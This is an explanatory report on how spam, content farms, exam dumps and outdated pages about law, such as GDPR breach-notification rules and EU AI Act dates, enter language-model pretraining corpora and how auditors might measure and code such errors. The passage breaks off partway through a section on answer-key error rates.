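# How low-quality web content shapes language models' knowledge of law and governance

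## How web pages about law become training data

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the text in a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. A later stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Crawled web pages make up most of a typical corpus, so much of what a model can tell a user about law and government comes from whatever people have put on the web. This material includes statutes, judgments and regulators' guidance, but also articles that exist to carry advertising and exam answers that no lawyer checked.

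Researchers have studied how much low-quality training data worsens models' answers, but mostly outside law, in medicine, politics and general web text. It is not obvious that their results carry over to statutes.

### From the web to the corpus

Suppose a small website publishes an article on how soon a company must tell the regulator that it has lost its customers' data. The article's route into a training corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of what it finds. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, reports that the archive holds more than 250 billion pages from 18 years of crawling.

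The saved copy of a web page is code, in which the article sits among menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Text extraction uses the page's markup to separate the article from the rest, but it often fails. *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-Mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024) lists bad extraction among the main reasons for the poor quality of web corpora. In legal text, losing even a few words can remove essential information. One machine extraction of DATUREX's *Art. 33 GDPR*, a copy of the relevant EU article on a Dresden data-protection firm's site, begins "In the case of a , the shall without undue delay". The missing words are "personal data breach" and "controller", probably dropped because they were links on the site and the extractor discarded link text. The extraction keeps the 72-hour deadline and a complete, accurate AI-generated summary above the article,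 so a model trained on that copy would learn the law from the summary.

The next step is heuristic filtering, which uses fixed rules to drop pages by their surface features. Perełkiewicz and Poświata list rules against pages that are too short, pages where more than 90% of lines start with a bullet, and pages where more than 30% of sentences end in an ellipsis. Some pipelines also remove text containing phrases such as "privacy policy", "cookie policy" or "terms of use" because these usually mark boilerplate, though an article about data-protection law may well use all of them to discuss its subject.

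Developers use language identification, which estimates a page's language from patterns of letters and words, to keep pages in the languages they want. In one Common Crawl archive from late 2023, Perełkiewicz and Poświata report, 44.42% of the content was English, 5.44% German and 1.75% Polish. EU law exists in 24 equally valid language versions, but the amount of commentary on it on the web varies by language. Much of the non-English text is also machine translation, which tends to garble dates and figures, including legal deadlines.

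Deduplication compares pages or passages and removes the repeats. About 40% of the data in 84 Common Crawl archives was exact duplicates. Removing them can limit the harm from a wrong article that many sites have copied, provided nobody reworded it. CCNet, a widely used cleaning pipeline, puts paragraphs into lower case, strips the punctuation and replaces numbers with zeros before comparing them. This is sensible for ordinary prose, but a legal paragraph giving a deadline of 72 hours would count as a duplicate of an otherwise identical one giving 96, and the procedure does not favour keeping the correct one.

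In the last step, a small trained model called a quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles text that developers have chosen as good. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, the developers of the DCLM-baseline corpus used instruction-style texts and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as the good examples, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from a large language model's ratings of educational value.

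Developers vary the order and details of these steps, but none of the steps compares the article with the law. Essential AI comes closest by labeling each of its 23.6 billion documents for technical correctness. However, a small model assigns that label from the document alone. A clear, well-punctuated explanation that gives the wrong deadline therefore has a fair chance of ending up in the training data.

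### Spam pages, content farms and exam dumps

Spam pages are made to carry links, keywords or advertisements, and any legal text on them is filler. Their operators earn money from the advertisements or by selling the links. Businesses that want to rank higher in search results pay for links from other people's pages, because search engines treat a link as a sign that the linked page matters.

A content farm is a site or network of sites that produces pages in bulk to attract search traffic, with little concern for accuracy. The owner earns a little advertising money from each visit, and on legal subjects can also collect fees for passing readers' enquiries on to lawyers. Since the income depends on visits, paying someone to check an article against the statute adds to the owner's costs without increasing revenue.

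An exam dump is a page of copied or reconstructed exam questions with answers, and often no qualified person has checked the answers. Some sellers charge candidates for the full set and post part of it openly as a sample, while other sites post everything and make money from advertising. Legal material gets into dumps from bar exams and professional certificates in fields such as data protection. Dumps also put test questions into training data, which is called contamination. If a researcher later tests a model on the same questions, the model's score will overstate its knowledge.

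All three definitions concern why a page exists, not whether its statements are true. A content farm states the law accurately when it copies a current statute word for word, while a respectable firm may leave outdated newsletters online for years.

### The rule on reporting a data breach

Reading one rule in full makes it easier to see what an error in a legal page amounts to. Article 33 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is a useful example because it is short, widely explained online, and contains a number.

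The rule covers personal data breaches, meaning breaches of security that lead to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or seen or disclosed without authority. The controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, must notify the national regulator (the "supervisory authority") without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller need not notify if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must give reasons for the delay, and one that lacks the full facts may supply them in phases.

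Two similar duties require notice without undue delay but set no limit in hours. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach. Under Article 34, the controller must tell the people affected when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, though there are exceptions, for instance where encryption makes the data unreadable.

An article can include the 72-hour figure and still get the rule slightly wrong in many ways, so a check that looked only for the figure would miss these errors. "Companies must report every breach within 72 hours" omits the exception. A second article may count the 72 hours from the break-in instead of from when the company noticed it, which may be a month later. A third may confuse Articles 33 and 34 and state that customers must be notified within 72 hours.

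### Place, date and authority

Unlike most facts about chemistry, a legal rule holds only within its own scope, which may not follow a border. The *General Data Protection Regulation* applies directly in all EU member states, and under its Article 3 it also binds organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving. Article 33 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting a personal data breach, and the same exception for breaches unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but the notice goes to the UK's Commissioner. "Notify the Commissioner within 72 hours" is therefore correct advice for a shop in Leeds with only local customers, but wrong for a similar shop in Lyon. A page that doesn't name its country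 may be impossible to mark as true or false.

The date matters as much, and Article 33 may be about to change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator of a breach from 72 to 96 hours. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), it would also require notice only where a breach is likely to create a high risk, instead of a risk. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position also sets the deadline at 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance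 but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council wants a national entry point for incident reports in each member state, instead of a single one for the whole EU.

None of this is law yet. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Parliament's talks have stalled over a split in its largest group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation. As of early December 2026, breaches must still be reported within 72 hours unless they are unlikely to result in a risk.

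The proposal can still cause models to learn the wrong deadline. Since late 2025, journalists, law firms and software vendors have been publishing pages that put "96 hours" next to "GDPR breach deadline". Many of these pages are accurate. Bright Defense, a vendor with a commercial interest, states plainly that the longer deadline was not law as of 20 August 2026. But a headline, or a paragraph extracted without the surrounding text, can leave out the word "proposed", so even an accurate page can lead a model to give the wrong deadline. If the Omnibus passes, every page that now correctly gives 72 hours will become a source of error unless it is updated.

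Agreement among websites is some evidence of a melting point, but a legal deadline is set by statute, however many websites give a different one. Official documents also differ in authority. The consolidated GDPR on the Polish regulator's site opens with a notice that the text "has no legal effect", since only the version in the EU's Official Journal is authentic. Guidance has even less authority, and it can be superseded. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, replaced the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Personal data breach notification under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) with its own *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022). The Romanian regulator's site still carries the old document, which is perhaps an awkward case for anyone cleaning a corpus because it has been superseded but nearly all of it is still good. The EDPB revised only the passage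 on breaches at establishments outside the EU and otherwise made editorial changes.

For these reasons, it is more useful to check individual legal claims than whole pages. A legal claim is a single checkable statement of what a rule requires, tied to a jurisdiction and a date. An example is "In the EU, as of December 2026, a controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of a notifiable breach to report it to the regulator, where feasible", which a checker can compare with the Official Journal.

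### What the law is and what it ought to be

No checker could do the same with "72 hours is too short", which is a normative statement. A model that offers such a judgment gives a normative answer, meaning one about what the law or a government ought to do.

People who know Article 33 well disagree about it. According to Emerging Europe's *Personal data, breach reporting, and AI governance*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, favour a longer deadline and a higher threshold for reporting breaches because they think these would cut paperwork without weakening protection. In a piece from the law firm White & Case (2026), a lawyer named Hickman welcomed the 96-hour deadline but expected it to make very little difference to most companies, whose first reports would be sketchy either way. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital-rights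 network EDRi, calls rejecting the whole package the safest way to protect Europe's digital rules.

Low-quality pages could cause errors in a model's legal claims and bias in its normative answers. A biased model might present one side's case as settled, or repeat the view of whoever published most. Researchers can check a legal claim against the text of the law, but they can measure bias only against a standard of balance that itself needs defending. The two problems also overlap in practice, because a page arguing for 96 hours may describe the change as if it were already law.

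### Four questions about a bad page

An inaccurate web page about Article 33 is, by itself, very weak evidence about any model. To show that the page led a model to give a wrong answer, one has to establish four things in turn.

1. **Is the bad page in the corpus?** For many models no outsider can tell. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documentation of 41 openly available models and model groups against 24 criteria for disclosure. Only two met the criterion for describing the mix of languages in the training data, and three the one for the mix of subjects. All 14 of the fully open projects gave enough for others to reproduce the data, and none of the 27 that released only the trained model did. Direct evidence will therefore come mostly from open corpora.

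2. **Does it survive filtering?** A raw crawl contains a great deal that no model ever trains on. What counts is the page's presence after extraction, filtering, deduplication and scoring, and filters may treat a spam page and a tidy exam dump quite differently.

3. **Does the model learn it?** One page with the wrong deadline competes with many that have the right one. Only training can settle how many bad copies it takes, ideally by giving otherwise identical models different amounts of bad text.

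4. **Does the answer change?** A model can absorb an error that never surfaces, because post-training has altered how it responds or because the assistant looks up Article 33 before replying. It can also answer wrongly for reasons that have nothing to do with the page, so a wrong "96 hours" does not by itself identify the text that caused it.

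## Finding the legal text in a corpus and estimating how much is poor

Documents in a pretraining corpus come with a web address and perhaps a few scores, but they aren't labeled by subject, so anyone who wants to know how much bad legal text a corpus contains must first decide what counts as legal text. A definition limited to statutes and judgments would leave out explainers and exam answers, where mistakes are more likely. If it covered everything that touches on law, it would also include news coverage of murder trials and elections, and any figure for poor quality would then describe journalism as much as law.

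The simplest way to find legal text is to list legal websites, such as those of courts, regulators and law firms. A list is easy to check, but there are too many small sites to list. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined an English corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and counted 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

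### Sorting pages by subject

Wettig and colleagues built a tool called WebOrganizer, which gives each page one of 24 topics, for its subject, and one of 24 formats, for its style and purpose. They wrote a short description of each category, had large language models label a sample of pages, and trained a much smaller model to imitate those labels cheaply enough to cover the whole corpus. The corpus itself comes from Common Crawl, after heuristic filtering and deduplication had cut 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Quality classifiers, which run after that point, change the shares again. Five categories matter most for law:

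| Category | Share of tokens | Tokens | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime & Law (topic) | 3.1% | 6.2 billion | Law in general, law enforcement |
| Politics (topic) | 7.9% | 15.8 billion | The legislative process, campaigns, social issues |
| Finance & Business (topic) | 7.5% | 15.0 billion | Tax, regulation, insurance, financial crime and litigation |
| Legal Notices (format) | 0.6% | 1.2 billion | Terms of service, privacy policies, licences |
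| Spam / Ads (format) | 2.2% | 4.4 billion | Spam and short advertisements on any subject |

WebOrganizer assigns each page only its most prominent topic, so an explainer on Article 33 could go into Crime & Law, into Finance & Business because it concerns regulation, or into Software, which covers use of the internet. An auditor who uses only Crime & Law gets a manageable 6.2 billion tokens, many of them probably crime reporting, and misses much of tax and regulatory law. Adding Politics and Finance & Business recovers most of the missing text but raises the total to 37 billion tokens, largely campaign news, marketing and personal finance. WebOrganizer has no format for statutes or judgments, since its Legal Notices format covers only the small print on websites.

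The small model also makes mistakes. It matched the large one on 93.5% of topic labels and 91.8% of format labels, in a test limited to pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. It presumably does worse on harder pages, and the test did not compare its labels with a human reader's. Crime & Law is a small category, so if the classifier mistakenly put just 1% of all other text into it, that text would make up nearly a third of the category.

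Developers use these topics to build corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes dividing a web pool of 8 trillion tokens into the 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. The developers did not divide the pool by format, so an auditor could extract the Crime & Law text directly but would have to run the format classifier to find the spam.

### Searching for citations

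Legal writers often cite rules by number, so legal text can be found by searching for these citations. Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023), in *MultiLegalPile*, used this method to extract legal text from mC4, an older multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. With help from legal experts, they wrote search patterns for references such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8" and kept the pages that matched. They then read 20 matching pages in each of five languages. At first, only 20% of the English pages were legal text, compared with 100% of the German and Spanish ones. Revised patterns raised the English figure to 85% and reduced the whole collection from 133 to 106 gigabytes. On average, about 0.1% of the pages in mC4 contained legal text.

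WebOrganizer's 3.1% is about thirty times the share of pages that Niklaus and colleagues found in mC4. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because a report of a burglary trial belongs in Crime & Law but may not cite a statute. Niklaus and colleagues also counted pages, while Wettig and colleagues counted tokens. Pages that cite law tend to be long, so they make up a larger share of tokens than of pages. If both sizes count text in the same way, the 106 gigabytes of legal text are about 0.4% of mC4's 27 terabytes, four times the share by pages. mC4 also spans many languages, each with a different legal share, and was cleaned differently. Niklaus and colleagues tightened their patterns to exclude false matches but did not measure how many legal pages the patterns missed.

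A citation search suits its original purpose of collecting good legal text, but it is riskier for finding bad text. A content farm's article stating that "companies must report every breach within 72 hours" may never mention Article 33 of the GDPR, so the search would miss it and the corpus would look cleaner than it is.

The legal share also depends on what developers add to the web crawl. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), which describes a Polish language model, reports that law and public affairs make up 6.0% of the tokens from Common Crawl, 22.0% of those from curated Polish texts, and 12.2% of the corpus overall. These approximate figures come from another automatic classifier, whose category is broader than Crime & Law. The mix of legal subjects can also be uneven. In one Russian corpus, it leans towards criminal and international law.

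### Labels for subject and correctness

The labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* allow a finer search. Each document has labels in twelve categories and can have a second label in each, so the Article 33 explainer could count as both law and computing. The subject codes come from a free scheme compatible with the Dewey Decimal system. The first digit gives the broad field (3 is the social sciences) and the next two narrow it down. In Dewey's numbering, 34 is law and 35 is public administration, and tax law comes under law instead of finance. Essential AI also labels the type of page, with "Legal / Regulatory" covering contracts and terms of service, and "Government / Political" covering proposed legislation and press releases.

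To test the labels, Essential AI compared them with those of two larger language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. It used a variant of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of documents on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for the subject codes was 0.88 for the first digit, 0.81 for the first two and 0.63 for all three. The codes should therefore separate law from economics fairly well, but they are less reliable at separating one branch of law from another.

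The "technical correctness" label, which runs from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct", had a kappa of 0.72 on the random documents and 0.75 on 871 scientific and technical ones. There are good reasons not to use it to measure bad legal text. The definition of the top grade mentions formal proofs and precise calculations, which suits mathematics better than law. The scoring is also lenient, because each annotator may give two grades and any overlap counts as agreement. Above all, a high kappa shows only that the models agree with one another, and they may all make the same error about a legal deadline.

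Essential AI asked six people to label 1,150 documents for subject, page type, depth of reasoning and educational level, but not for correctness, so no human check, by a lawyer or anyone else, supports the correctness label. Even on the four categories they labeled, pairs of people reached an average kappa of only 0.38 to 0.54.

General quality scores don't measure legal accuracy. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), for example, uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and describes this as only a proxy for later benchmark performance.

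### A first estimate of legal spam

WebOrganizer's figures allow a quick estimate. Crime & Law holds 3.1% of 200 billion tokens, or 6.2 billion. If spam is as common there as in the whole corpus, 2.2% of those tokens are spam:

200 billion × 0.031 × 0.022 ≈ 136 million tokens

That is roughly 100 million words. The multiplication assumes that topic and format are independent, meaning that a page about law is as likely to be spam as any other page.

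Wettig and colleagues offer some support for this. They measured the overlap between topics and formats and got a normalized mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means the two are independent and 1 means that either label fully determines the other. But that figure summarises all 576 combinations of topic and format, and legal spam is only 0.07% of the corpus by this estimate. If topics and formats were completely independent, doubling the spam rate in Crime & Law would raise the figure by less than 0.001, so a low value is almost no evidence about legal spam in particular.

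The assumption that legal text has the average spam rate could be wrong in either direction. Legal enquiries are worth money to site owners, which should attract spam, but newspapers' court reporting would lower the proportion of spam. The estimate falls to 68 million tokens at half the average rate and rises to 409 million at three times the average.

An auditor can avoid the assumption by counting directly. The public release of WebOrganizer's *Corpus-200B* includes the topic and format of every document and statistics on how often they occur together. Adding up the tokens of all pages labelled both Crime & Law and Spam / Ads gives the figure, although the classifier's mistakes still affect it.

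It also covers only one kind of poor page, because WebOrganizer has no format for content farms or exam dumps. A content farm's article might be labeled a listicle or a personal blog, the largest format at 22.9% of tokens. An exam dump might be labeled a question-and-answer forum or structured data. All of these formats also contain many respectable pages.

### Replacing the assumption with a sample

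To find those pages, people have to read some of the corpus. A good place to start is WebOrganizer's *Organize the Web* site, which shows random examples of each topic and format, with a warning that some labels may be wrong. Borderline cases from the site help the auditor write the labelling rules. The auditor then draws a random sample from Crime & Law, and two people independently label each page as spam, content farm, exam dump or none of these. If they often disagree, the rules need revising.

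Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 60 of 1,000 sampled pages are spam. The estimated share p is 6%. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 1,000, the interval is 4.5% to 7.5%, or about 280 to 460 million of the 6.2 billion tokens. This range is well above 136 million, so the auditor would conclude that spam is more common in legal text than in the corpus as a whole. Halving the width of the interval requires sampling four times as many pages.

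Very small samples give imprecise estimates. The 85% that Niklaus and colleagues found for English is 17 pages out of 20. Wilson's method, which works better than the formula above for small samples, gives a range of about 64% to 95% for where the true figure could be.

The estimate above is in tokens, so a page's chance of selection should be proportional to its length. Otherwise, many very short spam pages would inflate the result. The sample should also cover many websites. Pages from one site tend to resemble each other, so a thousand pages from ten sites carry much less information than a thousand pages from a thousand sites. The sample can be a small fraction of the crawl. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* used 224 randomly selected archive files for its classification work, about 0.25% of one crawl.

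Sampling can also correct for a narrow definition of law. Suppose the auditor also reads 500 pages from Finance & Business and finds that 10 of them are both legal and spam. That is 2% of that category's 15 billion tokens, or 300 million. Adding the 372 million estimated for Crime & Law gives a total of 672 million. The margins of error are 184 million for Finance & Business and 91 million for Crime & Law. They combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 205 million and a range of roughly 470 to 880 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from Finance & Business, so reading more pages there would help most.

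The correctness label can still guide sampling. An auditor can sample more heavily from documents labelled "technically flawed", where bad pages may be easier to find, and then weight each group's result by its share of the total. If the label is unreliable, the estimate will be less precise but not biased.

### What publishers' opt-outs remove

An estimate like this describes a corpus at one moment, and the supply of text is changing. Since 2023, a growing number of publishers have used robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages of a site, to tell AI companies not to crawl their sites. Compliance is voluntary. Two teams measured the effects in 2025, but neither looked at legal text separately.

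Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started from FineWeb-Edu, a large English corpus selected for educational value, and removed every document whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut its token count by 8%. They sorted both versions with WebOrganizer and found that the mix of content had barely changed, apart from fewer news articles, less science and technology, and more personal blogs.

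The researchers then trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten general tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the reduced corpus 42.8%, which is no real difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well left the average at 42.6%. Medicine was an exception. When the researchers returned text from major blocked medical sites late in a longer training run, the model scored 63.0% on a test of biomedical research questions, compared with 61.4% without that text. Law might also depend on specialist publishers, but the study included no legal test.

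Copying helps explain why the general effect was so small. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a page from the New York Times site. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the text.

The second study gives more reason for concern about reliability. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, was fully blocked by 10.6% of these sites, 25.2% of the top thousand, and 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets. They also grouped the news outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

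They also compared releases of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. This comparison can't show that blocking caused the fall. Over a similar period, the share of text with an educational score high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A corpus can evidently lose reliable news sources without any drop in its quality scores.

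Opt-outs could change the mix of reliable and unreliable legal text more than the amount. Suppose unreliable sites supply 10% of legal commentary and legal sites block crawlers at the same rates as news outlets. Removing 55.4% of the reliable text and 3.7% of the unreliable text would raise the unreliable share to about 19%. This estimate is pessimistic because copies of the reliable text would survive elsewhere. It also excludes statutes and judgments, which public bodies have less reason to withhold.

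The effect probably also depends on the age of the law. Common Crawl respects a block only once the site owner sets it, so pages it saved earlier stay in the archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, by August 2025, sites had barred Common Crawl from pages that supplied over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024. Good commentary on the 72-hour rule, which has applied since 2018, is therefore likely to remain in older crawls. Commentary on the 96-hour proposal dates from late 2025 onwards, when many of the more reliable sites had already blocked crawlers. An auditor who measured the poor share in a 2022 crawl would need a new sample for a 2026 crawl.

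## Checking legal pages for errors and following the copies

To find out how much of the legal content in a corpus is wrong, an auditor has to compare a sample of pages with the official text, then look for copies of each error, many of which will be worded differently.

### Coding a page claim by claim

The auditor first splits each page into individual legal claims. For example, "A controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours and its customers within a week" contains two claims, which the auditor judges separately. The auditor also discards opinions and advertising, since there is no official text to compare them with.

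The auditor then assigns each claim a jurisdiction and a date. If the page doesn't state the country, the regulator it mentions, the currency or the web address may reveal it. Dates are harder to find because most corpora don't include them. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their own corpus-building pipeline with four established ones, including those behind FineWeb and DCLM, and only theirs extracted metadata such as the publication date. An auditor can use the crawl date instead, but it shows only that the page existed by then. If a claim could belong to several countries or years, the auditor doesn't judge whether it is correct.

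The next step is to find the law in force in that place on that date, and a reader can easily open the wrong document. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), on the British government's legislation site, is the UK's version of the GDPR, despite the title. The same site has the EU's Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, but only as the EU first adopted it, with a warning that it may have changed since. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has the EU's current text.

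Finally, the auditor gives each wrong claim a code:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The claim misstates what the rule requires |
| Missing exception | The claim gives the general rule but omits a condition that changes the result for some readers |
| Wrong country | The claim is accurate, but for a different jurisdiction |
| Repealed or amended law | The claim was accurate under an earlier text; proposals presented as law also go here |
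| Invented authority | The cited statute, case or quotation does not exist |

Here is an invented passage for readers in the EU in December 2026:

> *Invented:* "A controller must report every personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A report made after 72 hours must explain the delay. Fines for failing to report can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover."

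The second and third claims are correct. The first is coded as missing an exception, because a controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. Only one claim in three is wrong, but in a corpus made up of such pages, every page would contain an error. An audit should therefore report both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of pages that contain an error.

The next passage, also invented, has a different fault:

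> *Invented:* "If a clinic in Munich loses patients' records and the loss puts the patients at high risk, the clinic must tell them within 60 days of discovering the loss."

Article 34 of the GDPR requires the clinic to tell the people affected by a data breach without undue delay, but gives no number of days. Sixty days is the outer limit in the United States' federal rule on health records, so the error is coded "wrong country". A coder who didn't recognise the number would have chosen "wrong rule" and missed that the error probably came from an accurate American page.

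Real pages can mix sound advice with errors. GDPR Explorer's *GDPR Article 33 Explained* gives sound advice about a misaddressed payroll email but wrongly puts violations of Article 33 under the GDPR's "higher-tier penalty framework". They fall under the lower of the two tiers. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* correctly gives the maximum penalty as €10 million or 2% of turnover under Article 83(4)(a).

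AuditFront's *GDPR Art.33* quotes the official text, including the exception, and then gives a plain-language version. The first sentence of that version gives readers 72 hours to report a breach "when a personal data breach happens" and omits the exception. It makes sense to code that sentence as it stands, because another site may copy only the plain-language version, and to note that the page gives the full rule above it.

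Careful coders can disagree about whether a close paraphrase is an error. In *Notification of data breaches*, the Greek regulator, HDPA, tells controllers to notify it if a breach is likely to result in a risk. Article 33 requires notification unless a risk is unlikely. The two wordings give different results when a risk is neither likely nor unlikely. Most coders would probably accept the paraphrase, but they should agree on how to treat such cases before they start.

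A claim from an odd source can still be correct. Clarip's *GDPR Article 33 (Full Text)* reproduces a version printed on 6 April 2016, before final adoption, but its statement of the 72-hour deadline matches the adopted wording.

### Stale pages about the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its parts take effect at different times. An amendment in 2026 changed several of the dates, so many explainers that were right when they came out are now wrong. These are the main dates now in force, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026:

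| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act, including most transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months. An explainer from 2025 that gave 2 August 2026 as their start date was correct then but is wrong now. A coder should record whether a page was correct when it was written and whether it is correct now, because failing to update a page is a different problem from misreading the law. A model trained on either kind of page would learn a wrong date.

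New pages can also contain outdated wording. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gives the correct new date for Annex III. But the article, from 29 November 2026, also states that the Article 50 transparency rules "still activate on August 2, 2026", almost four months after that date. The phrase may come from something written before August.

In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the Article 50 duties took effect on 2 August and "were not deferred". This omits the four extra months given to existing systems that generate content, so the page is coded "missing exception". Because those months ended on 2 December 2026, someone who coded the page today using only the current rules could easily miss the error.

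Official summaries need checking as well. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment. But the press release announcing Parliament's approval, *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), came out on 16 June, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) also places the vote in June. The May date is probably a mistake, and it doesn't affect anyone's duties, but it shows why the final check should be against the Official Journal.

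Corpus developers rarely look for outdated text. According to Gan and colleagues, none of the four established pipelines checks whether a page's content is time-sensitive. CORTEX labels pages for time-sensitivity, but the label shows only that a page could go out of date, not whether it has.

### Exam dumps and their answer keys

An exam dump may give only a letter for each answer, with no reasoning to check. Whether the letter is right depends largely on how someone got the question out of the exam.

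Some exam questions leak because candidates memorise them. *Brain Dumping is Prohibited*, a notice from the nursing certification board PNCB, describes candidates who remember as many questions as they can, write them down afterwards and share the list. Candidates don't see the official key, so the answers are what they or the people running the dump site believe to be right. *Why Brain Dumps Don’t Work*, from the IT certification body CompTIA, calls dumps inaccurate because they rest on memory and perception. A 2002 article in Certification Magazine describes gaps in the content, questions without their answer options, and technical errors. CompTIA has an interest in discouraging dumps, and neither it nor the magazine article counts the errors.

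Other questions are stolen outright. In *Caveon Speaks Out on IT Exam Security*, Maynes, former chief scientist of the test-security firm Caveon, says the firm bought a dump seller's entire stock for $200 in 2005. It received exact copies of more than 500 live exams from over 50 IT certification programmes. Maynes believes thieves decrypt the exam files on test centres' servers, which would give them the official answer key along with the questions.

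Some examiners plant errors in an answer key that should otherwise be nearly perfect. They add unscored questions to which the key deliberately gives a wrong answer. Maynes calls these Trojan Horse items. A candidate who gives the planted answer to enough of them has almost certainly memorised a stolen key. If someone posts that key online, the planted errors can end up in a training corpus.

Wrong answer keys spread easily because they look like right ones. *Miskey Cues*, a note for people who analyse test results, gives the example of a key that reads "ACDEBCDA" and warns that a garbled or misaligned key looks just as valid. If someone pastes a key for four-option questions one line too low, about three-quarters of the answers will be wrong, and every site that copies the key will repeat the errors.

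Shared mistakes can also reveal the copying. Suppose two sites both give wrong answers to the same ten four-option questions. If each site had erred independently, picking at random from the three wrong options, the chance of their choosing the same wrong option all ten times would be:

(1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 59,000

In practice some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of the three attracts 70% of mistakes and the other two 15% each, the chance is much higher:

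(0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 500

Even then, copying is a much better explanation than coincidence.

Most of the evidence on dumps comes from IT exams, and much of it is old. Maynes counted more than 1,500 dump sites around 2009. Training Industry cites a 2011 survey by the software company Symantec in which 28.5% of certification candidates had used sample or practice exams from the internet, most of them unauthorised.

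There is less evidence for legal exams. ISACA's *Candidates Beware* warns people about red flags when preparing for its exams, which include CDPSE, a data-privacy certificate. Certificates in AI governance, civil-service tests on public law and the multiple-choice part of US bar exams should also attract dump sellers, because much depends on the result and each question has a fixed answer. When an examining body publishes past papers without answers, nobody has to steal the questions, but the answers still come from an unofficial source. Answers to legal questions can become wrong if the law later changes.

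### An error rate for legal answer keys

Nobody seems to have measured how often legal exam dumps give the wrong answer. The closest substitute comes from MMLU, a widely used test of language models with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 100 random questions from each subject in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and published the results as MMLU-Redux.

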